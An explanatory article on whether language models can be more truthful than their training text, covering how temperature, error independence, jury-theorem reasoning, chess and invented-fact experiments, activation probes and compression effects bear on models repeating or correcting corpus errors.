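# Can a language model be more truthful than the text it learned from?

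## What would it mean for a model to be more truthful than its corpus?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it. Its developers train it on a corpus, a body of text that includes web pages, books, forum posts and scientific papers, a good deal of it wrong. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in the corpus from the tokens before it. Fine-tuning then changes how the model answers, using a much smaller set of examples, labels or rewards. Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as true or false. Even so, people who ask the finished models factual questions often get better answers than a random web page would have given them.

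If prediction is a kind of imitation, it is odd for a model to be more truthful than its corpus. How odd depends on what "more truthful" means. The phrase has at least four meanings, and the same model can be more truthful than its corpus in one sense but not in another.

### What pretraining rewards

At every position in the text the model spreads probability over all possible next tokens. Training then penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. The average of this penalty over the corpus is the cross-entropy loss:

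L(q) = E[−log q(x)], with x drawn from the corpus and q(x) the probability that the model gives to x.

Suppose that 70% of the passages that date some event give the right year and the other 30% all give the same wrong one. A model that puts probability 0.7 on the right year has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that puts 0.99 on it has an average penalty of 1.39, because its penalty on the passages with the wrong year is so large. The average penalty is lowest at exactly 0.7. So a model that imitates the corpus perfectly, if it samples its answers from these probabilities, gives the wrong year 30% of the time, as often as the corpus does.

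*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts this in general form. If several sources write the corpus, and each is equally likely to have answered any given question, the model with the lowest possible loss reproduces the plain average of the sources' answer distributions. Sampling from that model never beats the best source, because an average cannot score higher than its best member. But the proof requires the sources to be weighted equally, and the paper leaves open whether a model that weighted them by reliability could do better.

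Real models come fairly close to this ideal before fine-tuning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-trained model's probabilities should roughly match the frequencies in the text, because if scaling all of its higher probabilities up or down together would lower the loss, training has not finished. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show such a match on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. Frequency matching also serves as a baseline for experiments such as those in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), which uses corpora in which half of the worked problems are false. A perfect imitator would put 50% of its probability on the correct solutions, so any other figure needs an explanation.

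### Errors in the text and errors in the answers

Some kinds of error in training text do more damage than others. Independent errors differ from text to text, so no single wrong answer is repeated often. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) collected 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. One article placed something in Washington State instead of Oregon, another wrote "two tons" for 20,000 tons, and a third gave a price per gallon as a price per barrel. Most of the corrections changed a single word or number. Another reporter covering the same story might well make a mistake too, but probably a different one.

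A shared error is the same mistake repeated in many texts. Popular myths are familiar examples, but some errors in official documents are easier to count. The French text of an EU directive on the working time of road transport workers gave the period for keeping records as "at least one year", which the EU later corrected to two. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked 2,082 such corrections against a public dataset of EU law and found 1,989 of the passages still uncorrected. At least 124 corrected errors also remained on the web, nearly all on sites the EU does not run. When Gracia asked five models 59 questions about serious corrections, they gave the uncorrected version in 57 of the 127 answers that committed to either version. This evidence is only suggestive, because an AI model did almost all of the reading and grading, and a separate test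 did not detect a causal link between one of the datasets and a model's preferences.

Informed sources disagree about some claims. Iwamoto and colleagues give the example of a fact-checker who reads that the Amazon is the longest river in the world and changes "Amazon" to "Nile". Most reference works would support the change, but some surveys find that the Amazon is longer because they start from a different headwater or end at a different mouth. Nobody can score a model on this question without first deciding which measurement counts.

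Researchers have to choose even the general standard of truth. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, call a text truthful if it fits the facts that most experts in the field agree on. This works well for vaccine safety but can't settle questions on which experts are split. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, point out that the people who check a statement often do not know whether it is false, so they propose judging whether it was unacceptably *likely* to be false. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, a test of popular misconceptions, count "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, and they note that a model that always gave this answer would score perfectly. The sensible measure of truthfulness is how often a model's assertions are true, with abstentions reported separately.

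Models give false answers for different reasons, and one is that the corpus makes those answers likely. Such an answer is called an imitative falsehood. For example, when Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis, which many people believe and many texts repeat. Training a model to imitate its corpus more closely will not correct this kind of error.

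A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces even though it appears nowhere in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. It is unlikely that web pages gave all three dates as his birthday.

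Kalai and colleagues apply "hallucination" to any plausible falsehood. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the term more narrowly in *HalluLens*, comparing a model's output with its training data rather than with the world. In their example, someone asks a model in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo because its training data ends in September 2023. The answer is false, since the Paris games have taken place, but it isn't a hallucination in this sense because it agrees with the training data. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that researchers generally haven't established whether the training data contains the answers to common question-answering tests. A wrong answer on such a test may or may not be a hallucination in the narrower sense.

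### Four standards

The lowest standard is the accuracy of the average text, which is how often a random document that answers the question is right. A model that imitates its corpus perfectly would only match this standard.

The most common answer comes next. A reader would find it by counting the documents that give each answer and choosing the answer with the most. Joshi and colleagues describe the "classic view" as being that language models tend to produce the most frequent statement, whether or not it is true.

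The third standard is the best single source. Zhang and colleagues define a model as exceeding this standard if its average score on a set of test questions is higher than that of every source that produced the training data.

The last is everything that the corpus implies, including conclusions that no document states but that follow from several of them together.

An invented case shows how far these can differ. Suppose the lighthouse at Carrow Point was first lit in 1871, and ten documents in a small corpus give a year for it. The keeper's logbook, an engineering journal, a county history and a parish newsletter all have 1871. A travel guide and a postcard have 1817, with the last two digits swapped. The other four each have a different wrong year: 1870, 1872, 1877 and 1781. Two further texts do not date the lighthouse, but a memoir says it was first lit exactly one year after the wreck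 of the *Marianne*, and an insurance register dates the wreck to 1870.

The answers of a perfect imitator trained on this corpus depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely answer. At temperature 1, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to one, so the relative weights 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 become 16, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1. At zero, it always gives the most likely answer. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens when three websites copy the travel guide.

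| | Ten documents | With three copies of the travel guide |
|---|---|---|
| Average text | right 40% of the time | right 31% of the time |
| Most common answer | 1871, right | 1817, wrong |
| Best single source | right | right |
| Everything the corpus implies | right | right |
| Imitator at temperature 1 | right 40% of the time | right 31% of the time |
| Imitator at temperature 0.5 | right 67% of the time | right 36% of the time |
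| Imitator at temperature 0 | always right | always wrong |

At temperature 0.5 and with ten documents, the model is right 67% of the time. It is more truthful than the average text, at 40%, and less truthful than the logbook, which is correct. Whether the model "beats its training data" therefore depends on which of the two it is compared with. The copies also show that the second standard is not reliably higher than the first, because once the swapped digits have spread, going with the largest group is less accurate than picking a document at random.

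On a single question a source is either right or wrong, so a model can at best tie with a source that is right. A model can beat the third standard, the best single source, only over many questions, where even the best source makes some mistakes. If three almanacs each get a different tenth of the dates wrong, a model that goes with the majority gets every date right, while the best almanac gets 90% right. The judge must therefore use the same source for the whole test. If the judge could pick a new best source for each question, a model could never win on a fact that at least one document has right. The standard is harder to apply to a real corpus, because no source covers everything, and the best authority on lighthouses may be useless on vaccines.

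The fourth standard needs a looser sense of "implies" than the one in classical logic, where a contradiction implies every statement, because the lighthouse documents contradict one another. Here, the documents imply whatever a careful reader with unlimited time would conclude from all of them together. That reader would notice that the memoir and the register agree with the logbook, and would arrive at 1871 even if every document that named a year were wrong. No model can do better than that reader without luck or outside information.

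### Answers, probabilities and activations

Researchers measure three different things as "the model's answer": the text the model produces, the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and its activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output. To study the activations, they usually train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict a property such as true or false.

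The three can differ on a single fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never produced the full reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. A probe on its activations ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "BMW" near the bottom. Over about 1,700 questions and three models, probes ranked right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any measure based on output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any of its 1,000 samples. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the gap ranged from 14% for one to 57% for another. The researchers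 also trained the probes on labelled answers, which the model does not have when someone asks it a question.

Sometimes the knowledge missing from a model's answers is easy to recover. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answers "yes" every time it is asked whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Half of the conclusions are invalid, so it scores 50%. But its preference for "yes" over "no" is reliably stronger when the conclusion is valid. Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as "yes" raises its accuracy to 81%, and this needs no access to the model's activations.

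The choice of measure matters most for popular misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports scores of 0.44 to 0.64 for methods that judge an answer by the model's outputs, and 0.80 to 0.94 for probes that read its activations. The model states misconceptions confidently, so its confidence doesn't show whether an answer is true. The same model could therefore seem more truthful than its corpus when judged by its activations, but seem to merely repeat its corpus when judged by its answers.

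Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if what it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if what it believes is true. A model that repeats a myth it believes would be honest but deluded. They doubt that anyone can yet say what a language model believes, which is one reason to check its statements against the facts rather than its beliefs.

A model can also be *less* truthful than its corpus. Every hallucination makes it less truthful, and Kalai and colleagues argue that some hallucinations would remain even if the corpus contained no false sentence. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact*, a model with 3.5 million parameters learned from arithmetic text that contained no false rule, yet in one test it put about a third of its probability on strings that never occurred in that text. For a model with 86 million parameters, the share was 0.3%.

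Making a model larger does not eliminate every such loss, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests the two separately. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can complete the source passage when it is cut off just before the answer. To test knowledge, it uses four differently worded questions, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. If a model completes the passage but misses the questions, it has stored a true fact from its corpus, but a user who asks for that fact will not get it.

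## When do errors in the training text cancel out?

A model that imitates its corpus perfectly and samples at temperature 1 is as accurate as the average text. To do better, it has to give some answers more often than they appear in the corpus. Its probabilities reflect which answers are common, not which are true, but the right answer can be the most common one even when most people get the question wrong, provided their wrong answers differ. A model that gives the most common answer more often than the corpus does will then be right more often than its sources.

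### What lowering the temperature does

The usual way to make a model lean towards common answers is to lower the temperature. At 0.5, as in the lighthouse example, the model squares its probabilities and rescales them. More generally, an answer with probability p_i at temperature 1 has, at temperature T, the probability

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

Suppose 40% of the texts that answer some question are right, and 20% give each of three wrong answers. At T = 0.5 the power 1/T is 2, so the right answer's 0.4 becomes 0.16 and each wrong answer's 0.2 becomes 0.04. Dividing by the total of 0.28 gives the right answer a probability of 0.57. At T = 0.25 the power is 4, and the probability rises to 0.84.

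If the other 60% of texts all give the *same* wrong answer, lowering the temperature makes the right answer less likely. Its probability falls from 0.40 at T = 1 to 0.31 at T = 0.5 (0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36)) and to 0.16 at T = 0.25.

| Temperature | Chance of the right answer, three different wrong answers | Chance of the right answer, one shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
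| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both corpora are right 40% of the time and differ only in how their errors are spread. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1/T. At T = 1/2 and then T = 1/4, odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the right answer become 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1, while odds of 2 to 3 become 4 to 9 and then 16 to 81. At low temperatures, the model's accuracy therefore depends on whether the right answer is more common than the most common wrong one. With a shared error, raising the temperature would help, but it can't get accuracy above 50%, the rate the model would get by picking between the two answers at random.

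### The jury theorem

The reasoning dates back to at least 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about juries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. Each voter chooses between two options and has the same probability p of being right, independently of the other voters, where p is more than one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, for example, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 voters 98% of the time.

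Those figures come from List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001). Condorcet's version needs voters who are right more than half the time, and most questions have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin proved that with many options, voters only have to be more likely to pick the right answer than any single wrong one. If each voter picks the right answer with probability 0.4 and three wrong ones with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the right answer comes first in 51% of groups of 11, 77% of groups of 51 and 98% of groups of 301. If the probabilities are instead 0.4 for the right answer and 0.35 and 0.25 for two wrong ones, the smaller margin over the runner-up reduces the figure for groups of 301 to 83%.

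We can apply the jury theorem to a corpus by counting each text that answers a question as a vote. The temperature calculation took the vote shares as given, but the theorem shows that the right answer may not get the most votes. If only 11 texts answer the question, a wrong answer can get the most votes by chance, even when every writer was independent and more likely to pick the right answer than any other. A low temperature would then make the model repeat the wrong answer every time.

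Independence is hard to satisfy. Two writers who have never heard of each other can still make the same mistake because both trusted the same bad reference book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists shared evidence, concepts and conditions among the common causes of correlated errors. When such causes are present, adding voters helps only up to a point. In one version of the theorem, as voters are added, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

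Copying can make the most common answer wrong even when most writers work independently. In a classic model, each writer copies an opinion leader with probability c and otherwise answers independently. Suppose the leader is wrong and, as in the example above, independent writers give the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. The right answer's share falls to 0.4(1 − c), while the share of the leader's answer rises to c + 0.2(1 − c). The two shares are equal when c is one sixth, so if more than about 17% of the texts copy the leader, the leader's wrong answer becomes the most common one in a large corpus.

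Researchers saw errors cancel in the same way in neural networks before large language models existed. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled copies for every correctly labelled image. With 100 copies, about 11 labels in 101 were right, barely more than the 10.1 expected by chance, yet the best network still recognised 91% of new digits. They attribute this to the random labels pushing the network in all directions and roughly cancelling, which leaves a weak but consistent push towards the truth.

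They also tried making the errors less random, by favouring one wrong label over the others. Accuracy held up until the favoured wrong label was about as common as the right one. Networks needed more correct labels when there was more noise. With 10 random labels per correct one, a network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed 10,000.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

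Zhang and colleagues introduced the term "transcendence" for a generative model that beats its best single source. If f_1 to f_k are the experts who produced the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest possible loss on that data, and R is the average score on the test questions, the condition is

R(f̂) > max_i R(f_i).

They proved that lowering the temperature far enough produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the most likely answer would beat the best expert. (Their proofs use a slightly different temperature formula, but it agrees with the usual one at zero, which is the case that counts.)

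A model can therefore be more accurate than its source, even if it learned from only one person. If someone knows every answer but sometimes picks at random instead, the right answer is still their most frequent one, so a model trained on their answers can give it every time. The same holds for several specialists who are each perfect in one subject and guess in all the others. With ten specialists in different subjects and four possible answers, the right answer is given 32.5% of the time and each wrong one 22.5%.

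To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free online chess server. Their database held about a billion games from 2023, but each model trained only on games between players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned chess by predicting the characters of written game records, without being given a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish and forfeited if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

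The tests used temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

The gain came from a small number of positions. The researchers took positions from the 1000-capped model's games and compared its low-temperature moves with moves sampled at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised the average chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%. In most positions the choice of move hardly mattered, but in a few the improvement was more than five percentage points. We would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play sensibly but lose through occasional blunders, with different players blundering in different positions.

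Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues had earlier noticed something similar in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, which describes models trained to predict the moves of players at nine rating levels. Each model played above the level it imitated, and the paper compares playing the weakest one to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players". But averaging does not remove mistakes that many players make in the same position, and plenty of chess errors are of this kind. When a human made a terrible blunder, Maia predicted that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time.

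Zhang and colleagues think the effect stopped at 1500 because stronger players' moves are less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player with random errors added, but random errors alone don't account for the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. They found that moves did become less varied as the cap rose, but they could measure this only in positions with more than 100 moves in the dataset, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

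Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, offer another reason. They noted that the Maia models improve much less from level to level than the players they imitate. The strongest model, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, seems to play worse than those players, except in very fast games where there is little time to think. When Jacob and colleagues let the models look a few moves ahead, they predicted human moves better, especially those of strong players. This suggests that strong players look ahead, and that a model that doesn't can't match them, however many games it averages. The two explanations are compatible, but only the first implies that more varied data would make the models stronger.

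### Experts in an invented world

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with facts instead of chess moves. They invented the facts so that no model could have been trained on them before. To do this, they took the structure of a graph based on Wikidata, an online database of facts, and gave every entity a made-up name. The resulting graph has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts of 39 types. They then simulated experts, each with a private version of the facts in which some are correct and the others have one entity swapped for another of the same kind, such as one country for another. The experts produce paragraphs of sentences like "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss", and a language model trains on these paragraphs. The model's score is the share of true facts that it completes correctly.

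Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to beat all of its sources:

- Skill denoising: the experts all write about the same questions and make independent errors, which cancel.
- Skill selection: the experts know different subjects and write more about the ones they know.
- Skill generalisation: the test questions never appear in the training text and no expert can answer them, but the model can combine what different experts know.

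To test denoising, they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 10 million paragraphs. With 100 experts who each know only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right under greedy decoding (temperature 0). At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. Both results agree with the calculation at the start of this section, where about 20 experts give the right answer to any question and the other 80 give many different wrong ones. The number of experts matters because each expert repeats the same mistakes. With only a handful, the right answer may have no more support than a wrong one, and extra paragraphs from the same experts don't help.

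Skill selection works differently, and it doesn't need a low temperature. The proof that a plain average never beats the best expert relied on weighting the experts equally, and Abreu and colleagues dropped that assumption. For two experts a and b, they proved that transcendence requires

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0.

Here x is a test question, r_x(f_a) is how well expert a does on it, and g(a|x) is the share of the texts on that question that expert a wrote. On average over the questions, the expert who is better on a question must write more about it.

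Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the texts in their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that matches the frequencies in the text at temperature 1 is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, which beats both of them. If each writes half the texts in each field, the model also scores 70%.

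The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were right 90% of the time in both fields, the cryptographer were right 50% of the time, and the lawyer wrote 80% of the text in each field, the inequality would hold, but the model would score only 82%, below the lawyer's 90%. To outperform the best expert, the model also needs experts with different strengths. The experts' choice of subjects determines how much weight each gets, so the model doesn't have to work out whom to trust, which is a separate ability.

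In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues split the facts into 5,000 subject clusters and gave each expert a level of knowledge s, from 0 to 1, in every cluster. An expert writes a given fact with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 0, all experts write equally about everything, and at α = 1, an expert writes nothing about a cluster they know nothing about. They tested values of α from 0.8 to 1, with experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and accuracy rose with α.

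These conditions are favorable to selection, since even at α = 0.8, experts are five times as likely to write down a fact from a cluster they know completely as one from a cluster they know nothing about. The reason to study selection was that non-experts tend to share misconceptions, which makes voting fail. But the experts' errors in this experiment appear to be the same random swaps as before, so the experiment doesn't show whether selection can overcome a misconception that most non-experts share.

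Skill generalisation was much harder. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert perfect knowledge of a single cluster and asked questions that combine two facts from different clusters, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. They used a larger model, the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, which learned the single facts almost perfectly and also saw 80,000 examples of combined facts from within one cluster. On combinations across clusters it got 34% right, against 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised this to 37%. When the model could name the intermediate step first (the screenwriter, then the award), it got more than 60% right.

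Their explanation of when this should work relies on simplicity. A learner could memorise every combined fact separately, or it could store the single facts and a general method for joining them. The second option is simpler once the combined examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the fixed complexity of the joining method, and a learner biased towards simple solutions will then use it. The 80,000 combined examples already outnumber the 54,500 single facts, so either joining adds a lot of complexity for these models or their bias towards simplicity is weaker than the explanation assumes. Writing out the step avoids the problem, because the model then only has to recall two facts that individual experts had stated.

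### Votes on tokens and votes on answers

Lowering a language model's temperature does not always favor the most common answer, because temperature acts on one token at a time rather than on whole answers. Suppose 40% of texts correctly say that Anna Reyes designed a bridge, while 20% each name John Hall, John Marsh and John Pike. Anna Reyes is the most common answer, but 60% of the answers begin with "John", so at temperature 0 the model writes "John" and then a wrong surname. At temperature 0.5 it writes "Anna" with probability 0.31, the same as if all the wrong texts named one person. Raising the probabilities of the complete answers to the same power would raise her probability to 0.57.

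*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sampling each token at a low temperature is not, in general, the same as sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Low temperature favours tokens that can lead to many unlikely answers, while sharpening whole answers favours tokens that lead to a few likely ones. In a small example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with an uncertain token get a total probability of 0.308 at temperature 0.5, but 0.213 when whole answers are sharpened. Low temperature therefore only approximates a vote among answers, and does so poorly when different wrong answers start the same way.

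The evidence from ordinary language models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several models' answers on SQuAD, but that is a reading test, which gives the model the passage containing the answer. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that when models had to recall facts, accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose in every model and dataset tested, though it fell less in larger models.

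That fits the averaging account, but high temperatures also do other damage. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) covers thirteen models on a hard multiple-choice exam. Six of them lost 17 to 38 points when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. They lost these points because they rambled until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer, and they did not give more wrong answers.

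In other tests, temperature makes little difference. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 in four recent models on 1,094 questions. The share of questions with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), where models answer from supplied documents, temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in only 60% of cases. Accuracy typically differed by about two points between the best and worst temperatures.

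This doesn't show that errors fail to cancel. If a model already puts 99% of its probability on one answer at temperature 1, lowering the temperature can hardly change its answers. Fine-tuning can concentrate probabilities like this, so a finished model's answers at temperature 1 may not match the frequencies in its training text. A fair test would use a model before fine-tuning and count how often each answer appears in its training text, as the invented-world experiment could.

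*The One-Word Census* (2026) gives another reason not to treat finished models as simple vote counters. It collected one-word answers from 105 models to requests such as naming a vegetable. The most popular answer matched the category's most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. For example, 92% of the vegetable answers were "carrot", although "potato" is the more common word. The top answer's share averaged 63%, whereas sampling in proportion to word frequency would have given it 12%. These requests have no right answer, though, and how often a word occurs in text isn't the same as how often people give it as an answer.

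### Where web text may differ

The denoising result depends on errors that are random by design. Wrong answers on the web often follow a pattern. For example, people who don't know the capital of Australia tend to say Sydney rather than a random city. The main corpus in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* also pairs correct solutions with unpredictable errors. Errors that follow one consistent rule are a harder case.

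Abreu and colleagues also have every expert write the same number of paragraphs. In real text, some people write much more than others, so one prolific writer can outweigh many careful ones. Their selection result also assumes that people mostly write about what they know. That is plausible for technical subjects, where few non-experts write, but less so for diet or politics.

The model also has to recognise when different texts answer the same question, so that it can pool their answers. In the denoising experiment, every fact of a given type appears in the same sentence pattern, so the pooling happens automatically. Web pages word a fact in many ways, and if the model treats two wordings as separate questions, it counts their answers separately. The chess results show that some pooling across different situations is possible, since most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only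 once in the data and the models still improved at low temperature.

Finally, errors cancel out only if enough sources cover the same fact. Ten million paragraphs about 25,000 entities average about 400 per entity, written by up to 100 different experts. Many real facts appear in only one or two documents, and if one of those is wrong, no sampling temperature will correct the error.

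## What happens when many texts make the same error?

Neither a majority vote nor a low temperature can correct an error that most texts share. A model could still avoid the error if training gave true statements some advantage over equally common false ones. One possible advantage is that the truth takes less space to store. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, by Konstantin Krestnikov, tests this idea on small models that learn from contradictory mathematics. The latest version, from November 2026, withdraws several claims made in the first and reports a much smaller effect.

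### Why a consistent error is cheap to store

Predicting text and compressing it are closely related. If a model gives a token probability q, a good coding scheme can store that token in about −log₂ q bits, so a model with a lower loss would squeeze the corpus into a smaller file. Nobody could decode the file without the model, though, so a fair count includes the size of the model as well. According to the minimum description length principle, the best model of some data is the one with the smallest total

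L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the length of the model's own description and L(D|M) is the length of the data once the model is known.

Suppose a corpus of algebra problems gives each one a right and a wrong solution. The rule a(b + c) = ab + ac is short and produces all the right answers. If the wrong answers follow no rule, a learner has to store each one separately. But if they all come from the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c, that rule is just as short as the true one. Krestnikov therefore proposed that training favours consistency rather than truth. On this view, a model should learn the true rule in preference to random errors, but should learn a consistent false rule about as well as the true one.

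A perfect imitator would put 50% of its probability on the right solutions in both cases. If the truth has an advantage, it must come from real models' finite size and training.

### Why comparing two answers misleads

Krestnikov's program generated 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one incorrect step-by-step solution. In one corpus, the errors were random. For example, a wrong solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem applied the same false rule, so 3(2x + 5) became 6x + 5. The models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters and trained only on this generated text.

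The first version of the paper paired the right solution to each problem with one wrong solution and measured how often the model gave the right one a higher probability. The largest model did so in 85% of pairs when the errors were random and in 51% when they followed a consistent rule, which seemed to confirm the hypothesis.

But a model with no preference for the truth would produce the same pattern, because the pattern depends on how many wrong answers are possible. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers and the model can't predict which of them the corpus contains. A perfect imitator puts 50% on the right answer and 5% on each wrong one. The right answer is then ten times as likely as any single wrong answer, so the model favors it in every pair. With a consistent false rule there is only one wrong answer, so the same imitator puts 50% on each answer and favors the right one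 in about half the pairs.

The latest version instead lists every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced and adds up their probabilities:

share = p(right) / (p(right) + Σ_j p(wrong_j)).

A model that matches the frequencies in the corpus gets 50% however many wrong answers there are.

### Results for random and consistent errors

With random errors, the model with 86 million parameters had a share of 59.0%. Including only one sampled wrong answer in the sum raises this to 77.6%, so about two thirds of the apparent preference came from the wrong answers splitting their probability. The other nine points are a real departure from the corpus frequencies. A second corpus, in which each problem appears with either a right or a wrong solution but not both, gave 59.4%.

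Training only slightly penalizes a departure of this size. When half the solutions are right, a model that gives the right ones a probability of 0.59 has an average penalty of 0.710, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives them 0.5.

The models learned a consistent false rule about as well as the true one. With the false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four model sizes. It fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were about half a token shorter, and models tend to give shorter strings a higher probability. When both solutions had the same length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

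The smaller models are harder to interpret. With random errors on the main corpus, their shares were 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%, in order of size. A model that has not mastered the arithmetic spreads its probability over many wrong answers, which lowers its share, so these results do not show a preference for false answers. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no false solutions, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% for the largest model but 64.1% for the smallest.

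The cancelling effect described earlier also appeared in the answers that the models wrote. When it always chose the most likely next token, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule. The gap was at least ten percentage points at every model size, even where the share showed no preference.

Correct solutions kept an advantage when random errors outnumbered them. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that only matched frequencies would give correct solutions a share of 20%. The largest model gave them 36.1%, or 31.4% on problems with solutions of equal length.

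### What the first version claimed

Krestnikov withdrew three claims. The most striking was that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. In the experiment behind it, each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, chosen at random for each problem. Adding rules only divided the false answers into smaller groups. The smallest model preferred the right solution in 47% of pairs with one false rule, 78% with two and 88% with ten, so two false rules seemed to be enough to make it favor the truth. Measured against all the wrong answers, the right solution's share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

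A follow-up experiment varied the number of constants a false rule had to store from 1 to 64. As the number increased, the largest model's share for the right answer against one wrong answer rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, while its share against all the wrong answers fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

The other two withdrawn claims were that consistent errors do better than the truth and that the preference for truth over random errors exists at every model size. The first result was an effect of solution length.

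The follow-up also produced an exception to the main finding. A false rule that stores a single constant gives only one wrong answer per problem, so under the hypothesis it should do about as well as the truth. But the right answer's share was above 50% at every model size, from 55.6% in the largest model to 63.0% in the second smallest. Krestnikov does not know which property of the rule explains this. So some consistent errors do worse than the truth, and the hypothesis does not predict which.

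### Errors that a model can predict

The latest version suggests that predictability matters more than complexity. In a new test, each wrong answer is the correct product plus a number from a ten-entry table. The last digit of one number in the problem determines which entry is added, so a model can learn to predict the error. In one comparison corpus the added number is random, and in another a single false rule produces every wrong answer. The models were much larger than before, with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

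| Right answer's share, by type of error | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
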